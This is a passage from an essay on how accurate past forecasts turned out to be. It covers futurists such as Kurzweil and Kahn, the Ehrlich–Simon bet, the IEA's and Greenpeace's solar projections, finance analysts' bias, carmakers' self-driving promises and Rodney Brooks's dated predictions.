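Armstrong thought Kurzweil's forecasts were reasonably good but his self-assessment was very poor. The self-assessment may matter more for his later forecasts, because someone who believes 86% of his predictions came true has little reason to change his method. Luu notes that Kurzweil kept using the same method from book to book, much as Tetlock's hedgehogs held on to theories that had failed.

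Other futurists have graded themselves generously too. Luu describes one who claimed 5 out of 10 for predictions that most readers on a technology forum scored at 0, or at best 1. A futurist can also build a reputation while grading every prediction accurately. Someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 successes to advertise, and few people will look up the other 480.

Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked at Amazon and Google, reacted differently. In 2004 he published a list of predictions about computing, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu scored them at 4.5 out of 9, and Yegge replied that readers had been too generous. He had never claimed to be a futurist, so admitting mistakes was probably easier for him.

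Kurzweil also complained, fairly, that one commentator listed three of his successes and five of his failures but ignored nearly all the other predictions Kurzweil considered correct. Random selection avoids this problem. In Armstrong's random sample of ten predictions, five were at least partly true, four were at least partly false, and one was impossible to classify.

Outside graders also make mistakes. They may not know that a product exists, or may read an ambiguous sentence less charitably than its author would. The two volunteer groups that graded the 2009 predictions differed by 12 percentage points. Researchers could test for bias by showing some graders the predictions and others the same predictions with the meaning reversed. If the first group rated 60% of the predictions true and the second rated 55% of the reversed ones true, the graders would be agreeing too easily, because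 the two figures should add up to no more than 100%.

### Paul Ehrlich's famines and his bet with Julian Simon

Pessimists have made the same kinds of mistakes. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford University, opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. Neither prediction came true. According to Luu, Ehrlich changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s" in the opening, published even more dire predictions in 1990, and later denied that he had ever made predictions.

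Ehrlich's forecasts were pessimistic and Kurzweil's optimistic, but both men expected too much change, as Tetlock's extreme hedgehogs did. Each reasoned from one powerful trend and pushed back the predicted date when the change did not come. In a quick, informal check without scores, Luu found other well-known pessimists no more accurate than the optimists.

In 1980 Ehrlich accepted a bet from the economist Julian Simon, who believed that human ingenuity makes resources more plentiful over time. Simon bet that raw materials would get cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the bet covered $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less. All five prices fell in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque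 for $576.07.

The bet had a precise question, a deadline and money at stake, but it was only one bet. Metal prices tend to rise and fall together with the world economy, so the five metals were not five independent tests. Simon's victory also owed a good deal to the starting date. Metals were expensive in 1980, after a decade of commodity booms, and when the economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski replayed the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900, they found that Ehrlich would have won most of them.

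Winning the bet would not have vindicated Ehrlich's famine forecast either, because tungsten can become more expensive while harvests grow. Simon was also as committed as Ehrlich, and was publicly known for one view of resources. A bet between two advocates will make one of them look wise whether or not commitment harms judgment.

### An expert panel on *The Year 2000*

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who turned to forecasting, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. The book drew on work at the Hudson Institute, a research organisation Kahn had co-founded, and established him as the leading futurist of his day. It lists 100 technical innovations that Kahn and Wiener considered very likely by the end of the century.

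Richard Albright later asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade the list independently. They used a five-point scale, where 1 ("Bingo") meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 3 meant "Not Yet", and 5 meant "What?", as in "What were they thinking?". About 45 of the 100 forecasts had an average grade of 2 or better, which counted as accurate. The experts differed greatly in how many innovations they thought had arrived. They agreed most on concrete forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and least on vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

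Accuracy also depended on the field. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with under half in every other field. Three of the four best-rated forecasts were about cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasting. Of the four worst, two were about human hibernation (for short and long periods), one was about nuclear explosives for mining and power generation, and one was about cheap missile defence. Electronics improved steadily, so extrapolation worked unusually well for computing, which also helped Kurzweil.

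Kahn and Wiener were far too confident. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, tries to work out what probabilities they had in mind. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. They also gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, which means probabilities between 17% and 83%. The 100 main forecasts must therefore have seemed more than 83% likely. If they had given each one exactly 83%, their average Brier score would have been

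0.45 × (0.83 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.83 − 0)² ≈ 0.39

A forecaster who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The authors said elsewhere that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, but Muehlhauser takes this to refer to the book's broad scenarios rather than its list of technologies.

A score of 45% may still reflect some foresight, because someone picking innovations at random from 1967 science magazines might have done much worse. Muehlhauser points out that nobody asked other experts at the time how likely they thought the same 100 innovations were, so there is nothing to compare the score with.

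### Are futurists' records "fine" or poor?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2022 that the record of past futurists looked "fine". He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and he wanted to know whether earlier futurists' failures were a reason to dismiss such claims. He commissioned Arb Research, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin's forecasting group, to score predictions by the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose these writers because they were famous for their stories rather than for correct predictions.

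Arb collected about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, extracted the predictions and graded them for accuracy and difficulty. Karnofsky looked at the predictions for 30 or more years ahead and concluded that Asimov had been right about half the time, often on points that were far from obvious. Clarke had a similar score, but his successes were less impressive. Heinlein was right about 35% of the time, and some of his correct predictions, such as that there would be no time travel, were easy to make. Karnofsky rated Kurzweil somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine".

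Luu came to the opposite conclusion after working through Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the part of his 1997 book that Luu read. Patrick Dixon, a business writer, did best with 10%. Most of the others made predictions that were too vague to score or too far in the future, and the few predictions that Luu could check were nearly all wrong.

Much of this dispute is about vague predictions. Arb sorted predictions into right, wrong, and "ambiguous or near miss", and Karnofsky left out the last group. Luu would leave out the ambiguous ones but count near misses as wrong. If 40 predictions are right, 40 are wrong and 20 are near misses, Karnofsky's method gives an accuracy of 50% and Luu's gives 40%. Luu also refuses to score predictions that something "may" happen. Arb had marked one of these as right, a statement that computers' power to foster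 creativity "may well" be used to the full.

Luu's rule removes many easy successes. But under it, futurists also get no credit for expressing doubt, even though Luu criticizes them for being too certain. Luu concedes that even on a stricter count, Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein would do much better than the futurists on Wikipedia's list.

The two also chose different people, and neither group is representative of futurists in general. But neither chose people because they had been right, which is the usual flaw in lists of great predictions. Luu also looked at a second group, several forecasters remembered as accurate, and acknowledges that this group may be biased as a result.

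It isn't clear what percentage would count as good. Bryan Caplan, the economist who defended Tetlock's experts against the comparison with a chimp, has won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. At least one win was lucky. He bet in 2008 that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) mentions an earlier assessment in which 13 of 18 long-range predictions, or 72%, held up. These figures can't be ranked against Kaku's 3%, because forecasters can raise their percentage by choosing safer predictions.

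It would be better to compare Kurzweil's predictions with what other people expected at the time. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* remembered reading Kurzweil's book in high school, shortly after it came out, and noting in the margins which predictions seemed right. A few hundred copies annotated this way would have shown whether Kurzweil knew more than his readers did.

Both graders' views could have influenced their choices. Luu accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up towards the conclusion he favoured, and Luu's strict readings consistently lower the scores. They also asked somewhat different questions. Karnofsky wanted to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the distant future, and getting half of a set of difficult predictions right suggests that they can. Luu's conclusion is safer for someone who has to plan around a date, because even lenient outside graders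 found that most of what Kurzweil expected by 2019 had not happened. We can't conclude from these grades that futurists did worse than neutral forecasters would have, because no neutral forecasters answered the same questions.

The most successful forecasters in Luu's review, Microsoft's leaders, had a larger financial stake than any of the futurists. Their memos from the 1990s, including some by Bill Gates, became public through the legal case against the company. The memos gave few dates, so Luu could not score them, but they correctly described how the web browser might become a more important platform than Windows, Microsoft's main product. Luu credits the executives' detailed knowledge of the technology. Writing to one another, with nothing to gain from exaggerating, may also have helped. But Microsoft's leaders were sometimes wrong despite their inside knowledge. In 2007 Steve Ballmer,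 by then chief executive, said publicly that the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market.

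## Solar power: campaigners against the official energy agency

Solar power provides the comparison that is missing for the futurists, because an official agency and a campaign group published figures for the same quantity over the same years. Industrialised countries set up the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 1974, and governments and energy companies use its annual *World Energy Outlook* for planning. Greenpeace, which campaigns against fossil fuels and nuclear power, began publishing rival scenarios, titled *Energy [R]evolution*, in 2007. Greenpeace's figures for solar power were much closer to what happened, and defenders of advocates' forecasts cite this case more than any other.

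Greenpeace was clearly committed, and the renewable energy industry, which had money at stake, helped write its scenarios. The IEA had no comparable stake. The campaigners also had technical expertise, since engineers at the German Aerospace Centre helped write the scenarios, according to the 2010 edition of Greenpeace's *energy [r]evolution*.

### Solar capacity, edition by edition

Solar power is usually measured by capacity, the most electricity that all installed panels could produce at once in full sun. One gigawatt (GW) is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The figures below are for photovoltaic panels, which turn light directly into electricity.

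In 2000 the IEA projected 18 GW of solar capacity worldwide by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. In *Solar Generation* (2001), Greenpeace and EPIA, the panel makers' European trade association, projected 207 GW by the same year. The world already had 402 GW at the end of 2017, and factories could make about 100 GW of panels a year, according to *Meeting Global Cooling Demand with Photovoltaics during the 21st Century* (2019). Installing that many each year would bring the total to roughly 700 GW by the end of 2020.

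| Projection | For 2020 (GW) | For 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2000 | 18 | – |
| Greenpeace and panel makers, 2001 | 207 | – |
| Greenpeace, 2008 | 269 | 921 |
| IEA, 2009 | about 80 | about 200 |
| Greenpeace, 2010, main scenario | 335 | 1,036 |
| Greenpeace, 2010, advanced scenario | 439 | 1,330 |
| IEA, 2012 | at most 300 | at most 560 |
| Built | about 700 | over 1,800 by 2024 |

Two of the IEA rows are estimates. The 2009 row uses the agency's figures for electricity generated (108 terawatt-hours in 2020 and 281 in 2030), converted to capacity at the output per gigawatt that Greenpeace assumed. The 2012 row starts with the roughly 67 GW that existed at the end of 2011 and adds 26 GW a year, the most that the agency's main scenario allowed on average.

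Around 2010, Greenpeace's main scenario was too low by a factor of two and the IEA's by a factor of nearly nine. The gap narrowed quickly, and by 2012 the IEA was about where Greenpeace had been in 2008. Greenpeace's projections were too low even over short periods. Greenpeace (2008) projected 21 GW for 2010, but the world reached about 40 GW. The solar industry's trade association, by then called SolarPower Europe, also expected too little. It thought capacity could reach 500 GW in 2020, according to *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* (2016).

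Published retrospectives agree on the direction of the error. CleanTechnica's *Greenpeace Aces Renewable Energy Forecasts. Surprised?* (2015) describes a comparison by Meister Consultants Group in which Greenpeace's projections for wind and solar were the most reliable of those it covered. In pv magazine, Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland summarise their study of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, which found that the IEA had heavily underestimated solar growth. Many of the graders have a stake in the question. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer argue for a fully renewable energy system, and Sven Teske, who wrote a critical review of the *Outlook* for the University of Technology Sydney, had led the work on Greenpeace's scenarios. Their sympathies matter less here than they would in grading Kurzweil's predictions, because a forecast of 18 GW can hardly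 be read leniently when the outcome was 700 GW.

### Wind, coal, nuclear power and energy demand

Greenpeace's record is worse on almost everything else. Its 2008 edition projected 893 GW of wind power for 2020, and the world had about 730 GW that year. That was a fairly good forecast, and the IEA's was too low. For electricity generated, however, the two were about equally far off. The IEA's 2009 scenario projected 1,009 terawatt-hours of wind power in 2020, Greenpeace's main scenario a year later projected 2,168, and the actual figure was about 1,600.

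Greenpeace's projections for the other new technologies were far too high. In 2008 it projected 83 GW of solar thermal plants, which use mirrors to make steam, and 17 GW of wave and tidal power by 2020. It raised both projections in its 2010 edition. The world built about 6 GW of solar thermal and 0.5 GW of wave and tidal power. Greenpeace expected rapid growth from every renewable technology it favoured, and only photovoltaic panels grew faster than it projected. This looks more like general optimism than a special insight into solar panels.

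Greenpeace also expected the old energy system to shrink too soon. In its 2010 advanced scenario, nuclear power's share of electricity fell from 14% to 7% by 2020, while the real share fell to about 10%. The scenario had renewables supplying 38% of electricity by then, but they supplied a little under 30%. It also had carbon dioxide emissions from energy peaking by 2015, which would have required a rapid turn away from coal. Emissions had still not peaked in 2024. That year, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030* (Evans and Viisainen, 2024) found that the IEA expected coal to remain the largest source of electricity until the early 2030s. Greenpeace knew how much coal power was being built. *The silent Energy [R]evolution* counts more than 475 GW of new coal plants between 2000 and 2010, more than all the wind and solar capacity built in the same period.

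The IEA forecast total energy demand better than Greenpeace did. Greenpeace's 2008 scenario had demand rising by 16% between 2005 and 2015 and then falling, but demand was still rising in 2019. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer, who strongly criticize the IEA's solar figures, found its projections of total demand largely accurate. A government that had adopted Greenpeace's whole scenario as its forecast would have underestimated solar power, electricity from coal and nuclear plants, and total energy demand.

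### Are the scenarios forecasts?

The IEA replies to its critics that the *Outlook* contains scenarios, which work out what would follow from stated assumptions, not forecasts. The main scenario in the early 2010s editions assumed that governments would carry out all their announced policies in full and on time, as pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011) explains. It left out any policies they might adopt later. Greenpeace can make a similar defence. Its scenarios started from targets, such as halving emissions and closing all nuclear plants, and many of its misses reflect policies that governments never adopted.

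This is a fair defence of part of the gap. A 2012 scenario could not be expected to include a solar subsidy announced in 2013, and several governments did strengthen their support for solar power in those years.

But the defence doesn't cover costs. The Energy Watch Group, a German-led organisation critical of the IEA, complained that the 2015 edition used solar investment costs for 2025 to 2040 that the industry had already achieved, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015). Assumptions about policy can't justify an outdated figure for what a solar plant costs today. Policy surprises should also sometimes have made growth slower than the agency expected. European governments cut their support sharply in the early 2010s, and growth there slowed, yet world capacity still exceeded the agency's figures.

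The IEA's scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050 is even harder to defend in this way, because it isn't limited to announced policies. In its 2022 edition, yearly solar additions peak at 657 GW in 2040. The world added 593 GW in 2024. A path to net zero can rely on other technologies, so a low solar figure is not strictly an error, but it suggests that the agency's modellers did not expect solar to grow so fast even with strong climate policies.

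The agency also publishes short-range figures that it does call forecasts, and it has repeatedly raised them. Its spring 2021 forecast of that year's renewable additions was nearly 40% higher than its forecast a year earlier, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’* (2021). Some of that revision came about because the IEA had expected the pandemic to do more damage. The distinction between scenarios and forecasts therefore excuses some of the long-range gap, but not errors that recurred in the same direction for well over a decade.

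### Constant additions and constant growth

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey describes the pattern behind those errors in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. In each edition, the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest installations, then assumed that yearly installations would stay at about that level. Energi og Klima's *IEA misses the point on solar* points out that the agency's main scenario in 2012 had average additions of at most 26 GW a year until 2035, although the industry had installed 27.4 GW in 2011 and capacity had grown by over 60% a year since 2005. The 2018 edition had yearly additions declining until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018).

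This can be easy to miss when growth is given as a percentage. In the 2011 edition, solar generation grows by 15% a year, from 20 terawatt-hours in 2009 to 740 in 2035. Spread evenly, that is about 28 terawatt-hours a year, or the output of some 21 GW of new panels. The world installed at least 17 GW in 2010 alone.

Constant additions are a reasonable guess for a mature technology, such as hydroelectric dams, but solar panels get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. The usual model, often called Wright's law, is

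*C* = *C*₀ (*X* / *X*₀)^(−*b*)

where *C* is the cost per panel, *X* is the total number ever made, and *C*₀ and *X*₀ are their starting values. Each doubling of *X* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*). If *b* is 0.32, which is close to the historical rate for solar panels, the cost falls by about 20% per doubling. Lower costs attract more buyers, who bring about the next doubling sooner. Greenpeace built its 2008 scenario on this idea and stated that cost reductions depend on cumulative capacity rather than on time.

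A projection with constant annual additions breaks the loop between falling costs and rising installations. Starting from 40 GW and adding 17 GW a year, capacity takes a little over two years to double, then nearly five, then more than nine. Costs therefore fall more and more slowly, and there seems to be no reason for installations to speed up. With constant percentage growth, every doubling takes the same time.

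EVWIND's *IEA – Foster Solar energy* gives world solar capacity as 1.5 GW in 2000 and about 40 GW at the end of 2010, an average growth rate of 39% a year. Someone at the end of 2010 could have projected either 17 GW of additions every year or another decade of 39% growth, and after ten years the two projections would differ greatly.

| End of year | Constant additions (GW) | Constant growth (GW) | Built (GW) |
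|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2014 | 108 | 149 | 178 |
| 2017 | 159 | 398 | 402 |
| 2020 | 210 | 1,067 | about 700 |

The projection that assumed constant growth was almost exactly right after seven years and about 50% too high after ten. The one that assumed constant additions was too low throughout, and by 2020 it was less than a third of the real figure. If panel prices fall 20% with each doubling of capacity, constant additions also imply a 41% fall over the decade, compared with 65% for constant growth.

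A simple statistical forecast gives a similar answer without any assumption about installations. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) treats a technology's cost as falling at a steady average rate with random variation around it, so the forecast is a range that widens with time. Solar panel prices had fallen by roughly 10% a year since about 1980, and ten more years at that rate would make them about 65% cheaper. The two figures agree because Wright's law, combined with steady growth in production, also implies a steady decline in cost.

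Extrapolating costs is safer than extrapolating capacity, because panels can keep getting cheaper while grids, land and demand limit how many are installed. The same paper also projects capacity, as an illustration. Solar energy grew by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, and at that rate it would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027, but it will fall far short of that.

*Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares statistical cost forecasts with the scenarios that climate researchers submitted for the latest report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Almost all the scenarios overstated American solar and wind costs in 2020, often because their "current" figures were projections from earlier years. When the paper resets every scenario to the same starting cost, only 25% of them remain above the statistical forecast. Most modellers had therefore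 assumed a reasonable rate of decline but started from outdated costs. By contrast, the IEA's installation figures had an up-to-date starting point but a poor trend.

### Institutional conservatism

The IEA could have made these errors without anyone there having a stake in coal. It must explain its figures to many governments, which gives it a reason to prefer small departures from the present, and it repeats its mistakes by reusing the same method every year. Teske suspects a consistent bias towards futures that cause the fossil fuel industry little disruption. He notes that the IEA was too optimistic about nuclear power and about capturing carbon from power plants. If he is right, caution about new technology can't be the whole explanation, since carbon capture is also new. But we can't tell from the pattern of errors what motivated them, and Teske was reviewing a rival's work.

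Errors of this kind can also spread among institutions that look independent. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* explains that modellers often use IEA scenarios to calibrate the scenarios that inform the IPCC. A minister who found that several respected bodies expected little from solar power might have been relying on a single assumption that they shared.

Some forecasters who were not campaigners also expected more solar growth than the IEA did. The consultancy McKinsey forecast rapid growth when the IEA's 2012 edition did not. In 2015 the market analysts at Bloomberg New Energy Finance forecast continued growth while the agency forecast flat additions, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. Anyone who extrapolated the trend could have done as well. Greenpeace's success is also a hand-picked case, since other campaigners and companies promised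 as much for technologies that stalled, including carbon capture and green hydrogen.

A decision-maker can look for this sort of bias by comparing successive editions of an institution's forecasts. If forecasters use their information well, nobody should be able to predict which way they will revise their figures. The IEA raised its solar figures so regularly that a reader in 2015 could have improved on the latest edition by assuming that the next would be higher. The same test gave no reason to adjust its figures for total demand. *Beyond 2050* (2025) applies this reasoning when it treats even the agency's net-zero scenario as possibly conservative for solar power. The correction needs checking against each new edition, though. The IEA now expects solar to become the world's largest source of electricity by 2033, and a reader who automatically raises its solar forecast could end up too high.

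## Companies forecasting their own products: self-driving cars and AI

Greenpeace wanted solar power to grow, but its income did not depend on selling panels. The head of a company has a larger stake in a forecast about the company's own product, but also sees test results and budgets that outsiders don't. Finance is a good field for studying the effect of such a stake, because exporters, banks and economists with known interests make thousands of forecasts that can be checked within months.

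### Currency, share and growth forecasts

Ito (1988), in *Foreign Exchange Rate Expectations*, analysed a survey that asked 44 Japanese companies twice a month to forecast the yen's exchange rate against the dollar one, three and six months ahead. A weak yen raises exporters' earnings and lowers importers'. Over 51 rounds of the survey between 1985 and 1987, exporters forecast a weaker yen than importers, by 1.2 percentage points at one month, 1.4 at three and 2.3 at six. Ito called these forecasts "wishful expectations".

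The importers' forecasts were more accurate, but the yen happened to rise sharply in those two years, which is what importers wanted. On average, importers expected the yen to rise 1.9% in a month and exporters expected 0.8%, and it rose 2.1%. Over six months, importers expected a rise of about 0.4% and exporters a fall of about 1.8%, and the yen rose 12%. Both groups' six-month errors were therefore several times larger than the difference between their forecasts.

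Ito could not tell whether the exporters believed their forecasts. They may have let hope influence their judgment, or repeated exchange rates that their companies set for internal accounts and skewed to encourage the sales department. He thought they were less likely to be deliberately manipulating the published average, since each company was only one of 44. The exporters' bias was roughly constant and did not come from reacting differently to news, so a reader could have corrected for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

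Stock analysts provide a better test, because the same firms make forecasts with and without a stake. An investment bank that sells a company's first shares to the public also employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. These analysts might know more than their rivals, since the bank has examined the company closely, but the bank also wants to keep the company as a client. Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, collected 214 "buy" recommendations on American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. A year after the recommendation, shares recommended by the company's own bank had trailed those of similar-sized companies by 5.3% on average, while shares recommended by analysts at other firms had beaten the same benchmark by 13.1%.

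The banks did not simply employ worse analysts. At 12 of the 14 main firms, recommendations did better when the company was not a client. The banks also tended to recommend clients whose shares had just fallen, which is when a client most needs help. Investors did not allow for this enough, though they seem to have allowed for some of it. Prices rose by 2.7% when a company's own bank recommended it and by 4.4% when someone else did, although that difference could be due to chance.

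Penalties reduced the bias. In 2003, American regulators reached a settlement with 12 large banks over biased research. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque 2017) reports that analysts' extra optimism about clients then fell by as much as 81% at those banks and had disappeared by 2009. In the first years, the remaining optimism came from analysts hired before the settlement. Analysts stayed strongly biased at other banks, which had to follow new industry-wide rules but had paid no penalty. This is good evidence that incentives caused much of the optimism, since fining a bank should not change what its analysts sincerely believe about clients.

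Having a stake in the outcome does not always bias forecasts in the forecaster's favour, though. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum) examined 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth from 1976 to 1995 and found no consistent bias towards what suited each forecaster's industry. *Strategic Bias and Professional Affiliations of Macroeconomic Forecasters* (Ashiya, 2009) found none in 26 years of Japanese forecasts either. This may be partly because nearly every company benefits from growth, and comparing industries can't reveal a bias they all share.

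What differed between industries was how far forecasters strayed from the average forecast. Independent forecasters, who live by selling their forecasts, strayed by 0.82 percentage points, and economists at industrial companies by 0.37. Laster and colleagues explain this with a model in which a forecaster who predicts growth of *x* can expect to earn

*w* − *s*(*µ* − *x*)² + *bP* *f*(*x*) / *n*(*x*)

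Here *w* is a base wage, *µ* is the growth rate everyone expects on average, and *s* is the penalty for inaccuracy. *P* is the value of the publicity for getting the number right, *b* sets how much of that value the forecaster gets, *f*(*x*) is the chance that growth turns out to be *x*, and *n*(*x*) is the number of forecasters who predicted *x* and would share the publicity.

Suppose forecasters who predict growth correctly split a prize. If growth of 2% has a 30% chance and 50 forecasters have already predicted it, each can expect 0.3/50, or 0.6%, of the prize. A lone forecaster who predicts 4%, which has a 5% chance, can expect 5% of the prize. Someone who needs publicity will therefore predict 4% without thinking it likely. Ashiya's results fit this account. Japanese research institutes, which gain most from attention, made the most extreme forecasts, while trading companies, which use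 forecasts for their own planning, made the least extreme and most accurate ones for the year ahead.

These strategic errors largely cancelled out. The average forecast in the American survey was more accurate than all but one of the 38 regular participants. Averaging would help less with company heads, because they share an interest in predicting early dates.

### Carmakers' promises from 2015 to 2020

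In the mid-2010s, many companies named a year in which cars would drive themselves with no human attention. The table lists some of the most specific promises.

| Who | When | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Jin, Baidu | 2015 | Driverless cars on sale in China by 2020 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | Complete autonomy in about two years | Missed |
| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021 | Missed |
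| BMW | 2016 | An entirely autonomous car on the road by 2021 | Missed |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | Missed |
| Elon Musk | October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | July 2020 | Basic functionality for full autonomy that year | Missed |

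The Ford and BMW dates appear in MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car*, and the Lyft and Baidu dates in Gizmodo's *How are you enjoying your autonomous car?*. Many other companies made similar forecasts. Nissan promised full autonomy by 2020, according to Automotive World, and Honda had talked of driverless cars in Tokyo in time for the 2020 Olympics, according to PlasticsToday. Journalists who compile old predictions tend to pick failures, so their lists probably make the industry look worse than it was. But Ford, BMW, Nissan and Honda were among the world's largest carmakers, and none of them was selling a fully autonomous car by 2021.

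Musk made at least 14 dated promises about self-driving between October 2015 and July 2020, and missed every one. If he was 90% sure each time, his average Brier score was 0.81, compared with 0.25 for someone who always said 50%. In February 2019 he said he was certain. The 14 promises are not independent, because he promised the drive across America several times. Every year from 2019 to 2023, he predicted that Tesla would solve self-driving by the end of that year. As with the IEA's solar figures, anyone who compared successive forecasts could have guessed the direction of the next revision.

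He was also wrong by a wide margin. Tesla started a robotaxi service in June 2025 and began carrying passengers with no employee in the car in January 2026. By early December 2026, it had 1,958 robotaxis registered in Texas, its main market, about 0.2% of the million he had promised for 2020.

Musk has forecast Tesla's own next steps more accurately. In January 2025 he said that a paid service would start in Austin in June, and it did, though with an employee in the passenger seat who could stop the car. In July he forecast that the service would probably reach half of the American population by the end of the year, but it didn't. A company can decide when to open a service in one city, but running it everywhere depends on when the software is safe enough. Hutton, Lee and Shu found the same division in managers' earnings forecasts.

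So many engineers and executives were wrong partly because a good demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. Musk himself said in 2017 that making a car work 99.9% of the time was not the hard part. If a car crashed on one trip in a thousand, someone who took two trips a day would crash about every 16 months. Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* quotes Jaguar Land Rover's head of engineering, who thought the industry could get 80% of the way very quickly but would find reaching zero accidents a challenge "for a bit longer".

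Inside knowledge sometimes led to caution. In May 2017, Ford replaced Fields with Jim Hackett, who had been running its self-driving unit. Meyer (2017) reported in *Ford CEO Hackett Sets Aside 2021 Autonomous Vehicle Deadline* that Hackett was reviewing the 2021 plan by August. In 2019, Hackett said publicly that Ford had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". Gill Pratt, who led Toyota's research institute, said in January 2017 that nobody in the industry was close to full autonomy. He was right, but his statement also suited Toyota because it was behind its rivals in the field.

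Even Waymo, the Google sister company that leads the field, has grown more slowly than it expected. In 2018 it announced plans for up to 20,000 Jaguar cars within about two years of production, enough for a million trips a day. In October 2026 it was providing more than 500,000 paid rides a week, or roughly 71,000 a day.

There is little record of what people without a stake expected. In 2016 Anthony Foxx, the US transport secretary, who had no cars to sell, said that fully autonomous cars would be everywhere by 2021, according to *Where's My Self-Driving Car?* (2021). He may have been relying on the companies' own dates. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, a list of forecasts from an annual review run by an AI investor, includes a more accurate forecast from 2019, that self-driving would remain mostly at the research stage and no company would drive more than 15 million miles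 that year. The graders marked it correct because Waymo had driven 1.45 million miles. That figure covers only California, and Waymo's total across the country was probably closer to 10 million, so the forecast was right, but by a smaller margin than the graders' figure suggests.

Company heads face few consequences for missing such dates. In 2024 a judge dismissed a suit by Tesla investors, accepting the company's argument that Musk's statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism. Judging by the 2003 settlement with the banks, companies would probably make more careful forecasts if they risked a penalty for them.

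### Rodney Brooks and "no earlier than"

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, was one of the best-known sceptics of these promises. He is a committed forecaster too, because he has a public reputation for deflating hype and has founded several robot companies, including one that has put 55 million cleaning robots in people's homes. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and he has graded them every year since. In August 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settled the last seven predictions with dates before 2030, some up to 18 months early. That left 19 open, including five about events he does not expect before 2050.

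Most of Brooks's predictions say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. For example, he wrote that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and some readers took offence at his pessimism. The share in 2025 was under 8.5%. He also said that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He is very likely to be right, since Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and 15 by October 2026. Anyone who planned around Brooks's dates for cars would have wasted far less money than someone who planned around Ford's.

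But "no earlier than" predictions are easy to get right, because they also come true if the event happens decades later or never. Brooks predicted that robots that could help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would arrive no earlier than 2028. The prediction counts as correct even though he now thinks these robots are much further away, partly because nobody funded the basic research he had hoped for.

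Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of arriving in any year. A prediction that it will not arrive for three years has an 86% chance of being right, and one that it will not arrive for ten years has a 60% chance. Someone who knew nothing about timing could therefore build an impressive record by predicting that much-hyped technologies will not arrive by fairly near dates. Predictions about distant dates are riskier, so they are a better test of the forecaster's skill.

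Predictions with both an earliest and a latest date are a fairer test. Brooks made a few, and in two of them this famous sceptic expected too much progress. He predicted that companies would be flying tourists to the edge of space more than once a week no earlier than 2022 but by 2026. He was right about the earliest date but wrong about the latest, because one of the two companies in the business stopped flights in 2024 to build new vehicles and the other paused its programme in January 2026. He also predicted that a major city would ban human drivers from a large area between 2027 and 2031, but he now doubts that any will.

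Some of his AI predictions were about opinion rather than the technology itself. He wrote that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. Deep learning is the method behind nearly all recent AI, including the chatbots and coding agents that came later. His prediction would come true if a handful of these stories appeared, even if they were mistaken.

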